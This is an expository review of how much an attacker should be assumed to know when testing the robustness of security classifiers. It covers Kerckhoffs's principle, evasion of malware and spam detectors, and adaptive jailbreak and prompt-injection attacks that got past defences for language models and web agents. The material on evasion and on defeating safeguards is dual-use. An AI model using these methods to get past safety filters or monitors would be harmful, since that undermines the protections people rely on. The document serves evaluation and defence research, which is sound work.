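# Attacker Knowledge in Robustness Evaluation: Do Security Claims About Classifiers Need White-Box Testing?

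## Adversarial examples, attacker knowledge and Kerckhoffs's principle

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Many classifiers are used for security, such as spam filters, which separate junk mail from legitimate mail, and malware detectors, which separate harmful program files from harmless ones. Most are built with machine learning, in which a training algorithm derives the sorting rule from examples that people have already labelled. A security classifier also has opponents, who will alter blocked files until the classifier lets them through.

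Robustness evaluation measures how well a classifier holds up against attackers. The evaluator plays the attacker and must first decide how much this attacker knows. Someone with a full copy of a malware detector may evade it every time, while someone who has only seen its verdicts may rarely evade it. Both results are true of the same detector, but researchers disagree about which should count as its security. A version of that disagreement is much older than machine learning.

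### How an attack on a malware detector works

A malware detector can examine a program file without running it. It lists the file's features, such as which system functions the program calls and whether its code is compressed, and computes a score from them. In an invented example, the detector adds 2.0 points if the program installs itself to start with the computer and 1.5 if the code is compressed, and subtracts 0.9 for a printing library and 0.8 for a help menu. It blocks any file that scores above 2. Malware with the first two features scores 3.5, so the detector blocks it. If the malware's author adds a printing library and a help menu that the program never uses, the score drops to 1.8 and the detector lets the file through, even though it does the same harm as before.

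The altered file is an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), describes real attackers who inject code that never executes, which changes what the detector measures but not how the malware behaves.

The point values in the example are the model's weights, or parameters. Anyone who can read them can find the easiest disguise in a minute. In a neural network, a feature has no fixed point value because its effect depends on all the others, so the attacker computes a gradient instead. The gradient has one number per feature, which is how much the score would move if that feature changed slightly. A gradient-based attack computes the gradient for the current file, makes the permitted change that should lower the score most, and repeats both steps until the score falls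 below the threshold.

An attacker who has the model's parameters can use them to compute the gradient. An attacker without them has to guess, submit files and observe the verdicts, or build a substitute model and hope that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the target.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A claim that a detector is secure means little without a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities.

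A malware author usually wants to get one harmful file classed as harmless. Other attackers want the detector to block so many innocent files that its owner switches it off, or want to extract private information from it. Attackers also differ in what they can alter. Some can slip examples into the training data (poisoning), while others can only change the files they submit to the finished detector (evasion). Even those changes are limited, because disguised malware still has to work. The dispute over attacker knowledge is mostly about evasion.

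Knowledge has more parts than the other two, and a defender can try to hide any of them.

| What a defender can hide | In the malware detector |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The kind of model, such as a points system or a neural network, and the features it uses |
| Weights | The numbers that turn features into a score |
| Training data | The labelled files behind those numbers |
| Training algorithm | The procedure that produced the numbers from the files |
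| Defence | Any addition meant to stop adversarial examples, such as a second model that looks for tampering |
| Random values | Numbers that the system draws afresh, for instance to choose which features to check in each file |
| Query access | Whether outsiders can submit files and see the verdicts or scores, and how many |

A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and its defence, but not random values drawn fresh at test time. A black-box attacker does not know the parameters, but may be able to query the model or train a substitute. Grey-box covers everything between, and the word is useless unless the evaluator adds which parts the attacker has. For Biggio and Roli, the attraction of testing with perfect knowledge is that it gives an upper limit on the damage. (That holds only if the tester's attack makes full use of the knowledge, which is a large condition.)

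They also warn that a "black-box" attacker still has some knowledge. The attacker knows what the system is for, and so roughly what kind of data it was trained on. The attacker also needs some idea of the features. Adding unused code to malware can fool a detector that scans files, but not one that runs each program and monitors its behaviour, so a malware author who doesn't know which kind is in use may waste every query.

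### Kerckhoffs's principle and its relatives

Cryptographers had to decide what to assume about an enemy's knowledge long before anyone trained a classifier. Their standard answer goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs (1883), who listed six requirements in *La cryptographie militaire* for a cipher that an army could use over a long period. The second is that the system must not need to be secret, and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they like.

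By secrecy he meant the secrecy of the tables, codebooks and machines, and he explicitly left out the key. His reason was practical, since if many people carry the codebook, any engagement involving one of them can compromise it, even if they are all honest. Today's version, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when attackers know everything about it except a replaceable key. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) draws the more general lesson from the second and third requirements that every secret in a security system is a place where it can break, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

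Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people often forget Kerckhoffs's requirement that the key be replaceable. This matters a good deal for classifiers because a malware detector, unlike a cipher, usually has no component designed to be changed. Its owner can retrain it, but the new model may make much the same mistakes as the old one. Anyone who wants to treat some hidden part of a classifier as its key has to show that replacing that part locks the attacker out again.

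Kerckhoffs also rejected his opponents' argument that a cipher need only hold for a few hours because wartime orders go stale and the army can change its keys. A besieged commander's message to the relieving army can stay sensitive well beyond the day, and he did not trust an army to keep changing its keys through the upheavals of a long campaign. Defenders who plan to retrain a classifier before the attacker catches up rely on a similar assumption.

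Claude Shannon made the same assumption in his 1949 mathematical theory of secrecy, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He supposed that the enemy knows the whole family of possible encipherments and the probability of each key. He expected readers to object that real codebreakers often don't know which system they face, and gave two replies. First, he said the theory can account for this uncertainty. If the enemy cannot tell which of three types of cipher is in use, the choice of type can be treated as part of the key, with a probability for each type. Second, he called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a user must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

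In computer security, the idea became the principle of open design. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design. Openness lets many reviewers examine the mechanism without weakening it, and lets a sceptical user check it before relying on it. They added that keeping a widely distributed system secret is unrealistic. In a footnote, they acknowledged that not everyone accepted the principle, especially among people used to military security. These critics agreed that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but some would still have kept the design secret, because secrecy can make breaking in harder and, above all, increase the risk of getting caught.

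The dissent is closer to ordinary security engineering than the slogan "no security through obscurity" suggests. Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this reliance as a weakness when knowing the algorithm or key data is enough to defeat the protection. In its longer description, MITRE accepts that obscurity can be a small part of a layered defence because it makes more work for the attacker, but calls it a significant risk as the main protection. The security researcher Steven Bellovin gives similar advice in a remark quoted in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. He recommends designing a system as though the enemy has the details, then keeping them secret, if you like, as one more hurdle. His example is the German Enigma machine, whose fixed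 wiring between keyboard and rotors delayed British codebreakers until they learned it.

Engineers object to relying on secrets partly because secrets can leak. But even a secret that never leaks can do harm, by keeping away the people who would have found the flaw. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, point to the history of cryptography, in which open analysis repeatedly exposed weaknesses that the designers had missed.

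### How the question entered machine learning

Biggio and Roli trace the study of adversarial examples to 2004, correcting the many papers that date it from 2014, when researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could fool deep neural networks. The first adversarial examples against a learned classifier that they know of were spam emails, and the argument about attacker knowledge began almost immediately.

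Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter was naive Bayes, which works much like the points system above: each word pushes the score towards spam or away from it. Each change to an email costs the spammer something, because a heavily disguised advertisement sells less. The spammer therefore looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through:

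$$\min \sum_i W_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \Delta LO_i \ge \text{gap}(x)$$

The sums run over the features that the spammer changes. $W_i$ is the cost of a change, $\Delta LO_i$ is how much it lowers the spam score, and $\text{gap}(x)$ is how far the score of the original email $x$ is above the threshold. If even the cheapest changes that would get the email through cost more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer leaves the email unchanged. The filter's designer knows all this, and can therefore work out the spammer's best move and build a filter that allows for it.

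The spammer needs every $\Delta LO_i$ to solve the problem, and those values come directly from the filter's parameters. Dalvi and colleagues therefore assumed that both sides had complete information. They conceded that this was unlikely in practice, but thought it plausible that each player could roughly guess the other's parameters.

A year later Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption unrealistic and asked instead what an attacker could learn by querying the filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit others to see the verdicts. The attacker tries to find a passing message nearly as good for the attacker as the best one, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This does not require reconstructing the filter. For linear filters with yes-or-no features,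 deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, but Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can efficiently find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The method starts from the message that passes and works back towards the spam, undoing one change at a time or swapping two changes for one, and keeps each step that still gets through.

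The researchers tried the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker didn't know the weights or the full list of some 290,000 features, only lists of English words that the filters used. When the attack succeeded, it did nearly as well as one by someone with full access to the filter. More than half of the successful runs needed at most 17% more word changes than the optimum, which the researchers computed from the weights, and none needed more than 50% more.

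The search took many queries, however. The median ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list, and the worst case was nearly 6.5 million. These query counts exclude the runs in which the search never found a usable starting point, which made up 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyze, and they expected that an attacker with some knowledge of spam could use far fewer queries. Even so, the gap between their outsider and an attacker with full knowledge depends mainly on how many test messages the filter's owner will tolerate. Lowd and Meek also left open whether knowledge that defeats a filter today would still be useful after the filter is next retrained.

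Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, used Kerckhoffs's principle to guide their assumptions about what an attacker knows, and warned that a system that relies on secrets fails once they are revealed. But they also warned that a defender may be "overly pessimistic" in planning for an attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and the data, and who can therefore rebuild the classifier exactly and design the best possible attack on it. They advised working out what a realistic attacker could know and measuring how much each piece of knowledge would help the attacker.

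They thought some secrets were safer to rely on than others. Designers should assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, as cryptographers do with ciphers. Attackers can often guess the features too, because so many systems use the same ones. It is more reasonable to treat training data as secret, since organisations often guard their users' data anyway. Secret randomness helps only if different random choices produce substantially different classifiers, and they knew of no strong guarantees that this happens.

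One of Huang and colleagues' case studies applies this advice to poisoning, where the attacker feeds junk traffic to a network monitor while it trains, so that it later misses a flood of hostile traffic. They tested an attacker who knew nothing about current traffic, one who could see a single link, and one who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. The attacker who could see one link raised the share of floods that the monitor missed from under 4% to 28% by adding 10% to average traffic. They acknowledged that nobody could be the all-knowing attacker, but included that case to find the limit of the attack.

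A laboratory with enough time can run all three tests and report each result. Researchers disagree about whether simply calling a detector secure requires a white-box test. Some say it does, because secrets leak and only a test with a fully informed attacker shows what the classifier itself can withstand. Others would test against the attacker the system will actually face, with the access and query budget that attacker could realistically get. Some would count certain secrets as part of the protection, provided the defender can say exactly what is hidden, why it will stay hidden, and how to replace it if it leaks.

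## The case for assuming the attacker knows everything

On the strictest view, a defence counts as secure only if it survives an attacker who knows everything about it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide for people who build and review defences, recommends that evaluators assume by default that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. It allows the defender to keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but the defender has to justify it.

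The case for assuming a fully informed attacker rests on four premises. Attackers will eventually learn how a defence works. A defence that depends on their ignorance will then fail, probably all at once. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand anyone who knows less. Finally, nobody should believe a security claim until outsiders have had a fair chance to refute it, which requires letting them see how the defence works. All four premises are plausible, but some are much stronger than others, and they don't all support the same test.

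### Can a defence stay secret?

Carlini and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even in a black-box threat model. They argue this only briefly, relying on Kerckhoffs and on Saltzer and Schroeder, who thought that the design of a widely used system can't stay secret because too many people handle the system.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is more exact about what a defender has to concede. Researchers had used labels such as "grey-box" to mean many different things, so the paper lists the separate items a defender might reveal or hide instead of redefining the labels. It holds that any convincing threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to submit queries. This minimum is well short of full knowledge, since a defender could meet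 it and still withhold the weights and the training data.

Some current work sets a similar limit on what the attacker knows. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences meant to protect web-browsing AI agents from pop-ups designed to mislead them. Its stronger attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but cannot access its weights or gradients. The stated reason is essentially Kerckhoffs's principle.

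But a company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep the weights in one place and give very few employees access to them. The weights are then much harder to steal than a codebook that every signals officer carries, so the usual reasons for expecting a leak apply only weakly.

Supporters of the strict view reply that the attacker may not need to steal anything, because queries or a substitute model may be enough. Carlini and colleagues therefore accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and queries reveal nothing about it. The weights of a large model may meet neither condition. But whether queries and substitutes are as useful to an attacker as stolen weights has to be measured, and the answer may differ between classifiers. There is a strong case for assuming that the attacker knows a defence's design, but a much weaker one for assuming knowledge of its weights.

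*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) raises an objection from game theory, based on a toy model in which each side is unsure what kind of opponent it faces. The defender gains by studying the attacker, and can also gain by being hard to study. The essay acknowledges that security experts dismiss such ideas, mainly because experience and theory suggest that people can always reconstruct an algorithm from a disguised version. That is a good reply for software that attackers can download and take apart, but a weaker one for a model they can only query.

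### What happens when the secret gets out

In the invented malware detector, a printing library lowered a file's score by 0.9 points. Suppose nobody outside the company knows this, so the detector blocks most malware. Then one person works it out and posts it on a forum. By that evening, every malware author can use the trick against every copy of the detector, and the company may not find out for weeks.

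The second premise is that once a system loses its obscurity, all of its robustness is at risk. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason for following Kerckhoffs's principle in machine learning.

Biggio and Roli use the same idea to sort defences meant to prevent future attacks. They apply the term "security by design" to defences built for an attacker with perfect knowledge, who has no need to probe the system. For example, the designer might train the classifier on simulated attacks or make it reject inputs too far from its training data.

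Their other category, "security by obscurity", covers defences that hide information from attackers who do need to probe. The defender can collect training data at unpredictable times and places, combine several classifiers to make the system harder to reverse-engineer, deny outsiders access to the classifier or its data, or randomise the output to give the attacker unreliable feedback. Biggio and Roli are cautious about how much these defences help. They consider it an open question whether randomisation makes a good substitute model harder to train. They also report that gradient masking, which deprives an attack of useful gradients, failed because attackers could compute gradients on a substitute model.

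"All at once" overstates the danger for some of these, because an attacker who learns by querying learns a little at a time. A defence that doubles the number of queries needed is useful even if it will eventually fail. The premise also concerns security that depends on a secret, rather than secrecy added to a system that is already well built. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, want AI developers to learn from the openness of computer security, but they concede that the intuition behind secrecy is "in a technical sense correct". If engineers take every known precaution and then keep the details secret, attackers may well have a harder time. Hall and colleagues object to making secrecy the main protection, because it gives the owner a false sense of security.

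Under Athalye and colleagues' definition of an adaptive attack, a defender who replaces the system every week to make leaked details out of date must still assume that the attacker knows the current version. The evaluator builds the attack after the designers have finished the defence, and if they then change the defence, the evaluator has to attack again with knowledge of the new version. A detector that changes every week is, in effect, fifty-two defences a year. The owner can learn little about the June version from a test of the January one, and an attacker with a working method can run it again after each change.

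Weekly retraining is a real protection only where it breaks existing attacks and repairing them is slow. If the repair takes one day, the attacker gets through on six days out of seven. If it takes ten days, the attacker never catches up. If the old disguise still fools the new version, the attacker loses no time. The strict position gives no reason to rule out cases where retraining does break attacks and repairs are slow.

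Biggio and Roli say that in some applications, reacting to past attacks, including by frequent retraining, can be more convenient and effective than only preparing for future ones. In their example, spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside images, where text filters couldn't read it. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. The spammers then added visual noise to defeat both, and defenders trained new filters on the look of the images. The volume of image spam later fell, though spammers moved on to other tricks. Each of these filters responded to an attack that had already happened, so none could have stopped the first wave. Biggio and Roli therefore also want designers to simulate attacks before release.

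### Does a fully informed attacker cover all the others?

The third premise is close to a piece of logic. Let $S(k)$ be the highest success rate that an attacker with knowledge $k$ can achieve by any method. An attacker with more knowledge, $K$, can always ignore the extra and use the same method, so:

$$k \subseteq K \;\Rightarrow\; S(k) \le S(K)$$

If the best possible attack with full knowledge gets 10% of malware past a detector, no attacker with less knowledge but the same goal and abilities can get more than 10% past it. But if 10% is the most an attacker without full knowledge can get past, an attacker with full knowledge could get anywhere from 10% to 100% past. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests partly for this reason.

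Some popular tests therefore prove very little. In one, the attacker designs adversarial examples for the original classifier without knowing about the added defence. Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying this attacker, because resisting it is the bare minimum for a defence. Two years earlier, Carlini and Wagner had used such an attacker themselves to show that some defences failed even against it. Other researchers then cited their work in support of the test, and Carlini and Wagner now regret not having made their purpose clear.

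A test in which the attacker knows little can still show that a defence doesn't work. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examines defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Its attacker doesn't know which defence is in place and uses prompts that are already public. The reasoning is that robustness to cleverer attacks wouldn't make up for failing against these prompts.

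It is risky to treat a passed test as evidence that a defence is secure. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or email. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares how well existing defences work against fixed attacks and against attacks that are revised based on their results. According to the paper, a defence chosen for its score on fixed attacks can fail once the attacker starts to optimise against it.

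An attacker needs time to use what they know, so the strict position also restricts what evaluators may assume about computing power. Athalye and colleagues argue that it is not meaningful to limit the attacker artificially, for instance to fewer than several thousand steps. If two defences are equally robust but one takes a second to break and the other takes ten, they don't consider the slower one more secure. They had just broken a defence whose designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", so they had good reason to be suspicious.

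Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere apply the same rule to defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They accept that some security rests on computation, as in cryptography, where breaking a cipher would take more computing power than anyone has, but a defence that can be broken in 24 hours with a cluster of graphics processors does not offer that kind of security.

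Schwinn and colleagues favour white-box testing but count computational effort as part of an attacker's capability, because it makes threat models more realistic. If a spammer needs a separate disguise for each of ten million messages, producing them on one machine takes about 116 days at one second each and more than three years at ten seconds each. The spammer can rent more machines, but Dalvi and colleagues' spammer would also compare the bill with what a delivered message earns. Nasr and colleagues answer that they are trying to find out only whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. That is a reasonable thing to study, but it doesn't tell the owner of a spam filter whether spammers will give up.

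The same group's results show how the position has changed as it has been applied to language models. The group got past all 12 defences it studied by adapting its attacks to each one and putting substantial resources into them. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded, whereas the original tests of most of the defences had found almost no successful attacks. However, the group found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, and it generally recommends methods that work directly on the text, including having people write prompts by hand. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly observes that the strongest attacks on image classifiers came from white-box optimisation, while those on language models often come from human experts.

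Full access to a language model's weights therefore doesn't guarantee a strong test, and an evaluator who runs only a gradient attack may do worse than a persistent person writing prompts by hand. For language models, people who hold the strict view now put less emphasis on handing over the weights and more on letting the attacker study the defence, adapt to it and keep trying.

### Can outsiders test the claim?

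The last premise comes from scientific method. Carlini and colleagues hold that a claim about a defence must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either unfalsifiable, because the designers can explain away every successful attack, or trivial to refute, for example by replacing the whole input.

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a proper claim: 90% accuracy on images when the attacker has full white-box access and can change each pixel by at most 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that lowers accuracy below 90% within those limits refutes the claim. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside the stated threat model may be useful research but doesn't break the defence, because the designers never claimed to stop it.

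They want researchers to release their code and trained model to make refutation practical, because a short conference paper rarely describes a defence completely. When Athalye and colleagues tested the defences from one 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

None of this strictly requires a white-box attacker. A company could claim that nobody with 10,000 queries will get more than 1% of malware past its detector. That claim is precise, anyone with an account could test it, and a single attacker who exceeded 1% would refute it.

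Defenders of white-box testing would answer that nobody can tell what a result on a closed system means. Schwinn and colleagues give an example from 2023, when researchers found that attacks designed on open language models also worked on proprietary ones. Soon afterwards, updated versions of some proprietary models resisted these attacks. Outsiders still don't know whether the models became more robust or the companies added a filter or some other obstacle that a slightly different attack would get around. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update such models without announcing it, so researchers may not know which version they tested and cannot repeat the experiment.

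Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies give researchers access to fixed versions of their models for guaranteed periods. Researchers could then repeat experiments without anyone publishing weights. This access wouldn't reveal why an attack failed, which is the part of the argument for white-box testing that still holds. The premise as a whole supports precise claims and fair access for critics more than it supports any particular level of attacker knowledge.

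### Should defenders publish how their systems work?

A company can test a classifier as if attackers know its design without making that design public, by giving full details only to its own testers. Many who hold the strict view also want companies to disclose the design so that outsiders can scrutinize it.

Hall and colleagues base this case on the history of computer security. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and hiding the system doesn't stop an attacker from finding it. Publication pressures the owner to fix the flaw and teaches other designers to avoid it. Their main example is anonymisation. Organisations used to remove the names from sensitive data and publish the rest, and early warnings about this practice changed little. Then researchers identified individuals in data released by AOL and Netflix. Organisations became more careful, and other researchers developed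 differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what published results can reveal about any one person.

Hall and colleagues argued from experience rather than proof. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) tried to supply a proof with a game-theoretic model in which some hackers report the flaws they find and others exploit them. Each hacker chooses which system to examine, and whoever finds a flaw first "wins" that system. Examining an open system is free, while examining a closed one has a cost.

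The result depends on who is willing to pay to examine the system. Suppose that examining a closed system costs \$10,000, and that a flaw is worth \$5,000 to an honest researcher and \$50,000 to a criminal. Only the criminal will examine it. In the general model, hackers differ in skill and motivation, but Park and Park prove that, with enough potential hackers, criminals are still more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

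The proof assumes that criminals tend to gain more from a flaw than honest researchers do, that closed systems can be broken into, and that plenty of people are looking. The last assumption matters because secrecy also makes it less likely that anyone finds a flaw at all, so an obscure product that few people would ever examine may be safer closed. Park and Park argue that the required numbers are realistic, because if an average of five hackers examine a system, the chance that nobody does is under 1%.

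A larger difficulty for classifiers is that the model doesn't cover what happens after someone finds a flaw. It treats discovery by an honest researcher as a good outcome because it assumes the owner can then repair the flaw. This is becoming less certain even for ordinary software, and Park and Park mention a growing backlog of unrepaired flaws as AI tools find them faster than people can fix them. With a classifier, the owner who receives one adversarial example may have no way to remove the thousands of others like it. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that, for this reason, AI might be better compared with biosecurity than with computer security.

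The same difficulty weakens a reply in *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025), which argues that a weakness visible even in a general description of a product's threats is probably hard to fix, and that the owner would have no reason to hide one that was easy to fix. It concludes that customers should be told about such weaknesses so that they can plan around them. That is fair to customers, but public weaknesses that are hard to fix are also the most useful to an attacker.

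Hall and colleagues do not ask developers to disclose every detail, and they name several ways AI departs from the security tradition. Engineers can usually separate a system's design from the private data it handles, as Kerckhoffs separated the machine from the key. A trained model cannot be divided so cleanly, because its behaviour comes from its training data, which may be private. Publishing that data could harm the people in it, but critics who cannot see it are unable to examine much of what makes the model behave as it does. Developers also train models to score well on some measure of success, and people who know the measure can game it. Hall and colleagues still see important benefits in disclosing such measures, but they know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because its owner has explained how it works.

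## The case for testing against a realistic attacker

Under the strict view, a disguise that only someone with the weights could find counts against a malware detector as much as one that any malware author could find in an afternoon. Critics think evaluators should distinguish the two by asking whether an attacker could actually reach an adversarial example, given what outsiders can learn and what the rest of the system does while they are learning it. Huang and colleagues had already warned about overly pessimistic assumptions, but later critics have been more specific about what to change.

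### Existing, findable and within reach

In the invented example, malware that scores 3.5 falls below the threshold of 2 once its author adds a printing library and a help menu. That adversarial example exists even if nobody builds it, and an attacker who can read the weights will find it quickly.

An outsider who sees only verdicts would have a harder time finding these two additions. Suppose malware authors can choose from 1,000 harmless additions, and all but these two raise the score slightly, so adding everything at once doesn't help. Neither of the two works alone, since the score only falls to 2.6 or 2.7. Trying the 499,500 possible pairs in random order would take about 250,000 submissions on average. If the company closes an account after 20 blocked files, each account has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of success.

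These odds depend heavily on what feedback the outsider gets and which file they start from. If the detector returns scores, the outsider can test each addition separately and will find both within 1,000 submissions. An outsider who starts from a harmless file that passes, as Lowd and Meek's attacker did, could also do far better than random guessing. "Realistic attacker" therefore means little unless the evaluator specifies what feedback the attacker gets and how much.

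For a fixed set of permitted changes, the three quantities always fall in the same order:

$$R_{\text{outsider}} \le R_{\text{informed}} \le R_{\text{exists}}$$

Here $R_{\text{exists}}$ is the share of malware for which some permitted disguise would get past the classifier, $R_{\text{informed}}$ is the share for which a fully informed attacker could find one with the computing power available, and $R_{\text{outsider}}$ is the share for which an outsider could. Researchers do not always distinguish these quantities. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call a neural network robust when adversarial examples are difficult to find, but they measure robustness by the distance to the nearest one, which depends only on which examples exist.

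Certified defences prove that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's verdict on an input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that this proof doesn't guarantee security. It covers only the stated kind of change and doesn't show that the verdict was correct, so even an adversarial example can be certified. Certificates also help attackers by revealing where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues would show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

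An attacker who knows everything about a classifier may also be unable to find an adversarial example that exists, because finding it would take too much computation. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved this for learning tasks they constructed for the purpose. In their main construction, each input carries a short digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce. The classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters the input has to forge a new signature, which is infeasible if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. With unlimited computing power, the attacker could succeed by trying every possible signature.

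The proof assumes the attacker can make only small changes to an input that somebody else signed. A malware author writes the whole file, and under this scheme could sign it too. Garg and colleagues leave open whether practical tasks such as image classification could get similar protection. Their result does show that limits on an attacker's computing power can matter in principle, which makes it harder to dismiss all such limits as artificial.

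### Who could know about the detector?

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a survey of attacks and defences, argue for restricting what the attacker knows about a classifier's detector, a separate component that looks for signs of tampering and rejects suspicious inputs. Carlini and Wagner had required anyone proposing such a detector to show that an attacker who knows about it cannot evade it. Miller and colleagues object that this requirement leaves out false alarms. A detector that rejected everything would meet it. They take it to mean that the detector must catch nearly every attack while rarely flagging a legitimate input. They suspect this may be impossible when the attacker knows everything, including the threshold for raising an alarm, and the defender knows nothing about the attacker.

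They think that in a security-sensitive setting where the defence is not common knowledge, an attacker would have to get this knowledge from a well-placed insider, and that it is unreasonable to expect a tamper detector to stop insiders. Organisations have other defences against insiders, such as telling staff only what they need to know and watching for odd behaviour by people with sensitive access. A test that gives the attacker an insider's knowledge should therefore include those defences.

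Miller and colleagues consider a grey-box test fair, in which the attacker knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. Attackers often know which type of classifier works best for a task, and they can train a substitute on their own data or on the target's outputs. A detector is harder to learn about because the attacker may have no way to query it and there is no standard design to guess. They also say no one had shown that a detector built by the attacker would flag the same inputs as the real one.

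Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for this test. The disagreement is partly factual, because it depends on whether an attacker could learn anything about the detector from outside. Miller and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this depends on how the system responds. If an attacker might receive the classifier's answer, the system should not reply "don't know" when it detects tampering, since that reply would reveal the detector's decision.

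An image-labelling service could follow this advice by returning an ordinary label. A malware filter's verdict is harder to hide, because the filter must either deliver a file or block it, and attackers can send the file to their own account to see which happens. The argument applies better to systems whose verdicts stay inside an organisation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) studies systems that monitor a company's network for intrusions. Outsiders can neither reach nor query these systems, so the paper calls white-box access to their gradients "highly unrealistic". It still tests against a white-box attacker, on the grounds that a method that holds up under harsh assumptions should do even better in practice.

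### An attack on a detector and classifier together

Miller and colleagues could cite an experiment with a fully informed attacker. *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) had introduced a detector that examines the values inside a neural network as it processes an image. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the classifier calls it a ship, those values may still resemble a cat's more than a ship's.

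*When Not to Classify* (2018), a follow-up with the same main title, sets out the basic version. The detector takes the class that the classifier chose, such as ship, and finds the other class that best fits the inner values, such as cat. It raises an alarm if the inner values and the classifier disagree too much about the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)} > t$$

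The sum runs over the two classes. $P(c)$ is how well the inner values fit class $c$, $Q(c)$ is the probability the classifier gives it, and $t$ is the threshold. Both $P$ and $Q$ are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the classifier gives ship 0.95 and cat 0.05, while the inner values give ship 0.3 and cat 0.7. The disagreement is then about 1.5. For an ordinary ship with the same classifier probabilities, but inner values that give ship 0.9 and cat 0.1, it is about 0.02.

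The white-box attacker in the 2017 experiment tried to fool both parts at once, on small colour photographs from a standard collection called CIFAR-10. The attack looked for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that would minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2 + c\,\bigl(f(x+\delta) + D(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

The first term is the size of the change. The function $f$ adds a penalty while the classifier is still right, $D$ adds one while the detector still raises an alarm, and $c$ sets the weight of both penalties. The search went through the image pixel by pixel, changed one colour value at a time, and kept each change that lowered the total.

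Larger changes fooled the classifier more often but were also easier to detect, so the attack worked best at a moderate strength. At that strength, about 25% of attempts both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. In the original paper, this is a percentage of all attempts, including those that never fooled the classifier. The 2019 survey instead describes it as 25% of the crafted images, which would mean that the detector caught the other 75%. At a slightly lower strength, the original paper reports that more than 40% of the images that fooled the classifier escaped detection.

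Miller, Wang and Kesidis concluded that full knowledge helped the attacker only modestly, because the white-box attack succeeded 25% of the time and an attack that ignored the detector succeeded 19% of the time. The comparison is rough because the detector was set to flag 14% of legitimate images in the white-box test and 12% in the other, which made the white-box attack a little harder. A better search might also succeed more than 25% of the time. The 14% false-alarm rate is high, too. At that rate, a mail service that checked a million harmless attachments a day would stop 140,000 of them.

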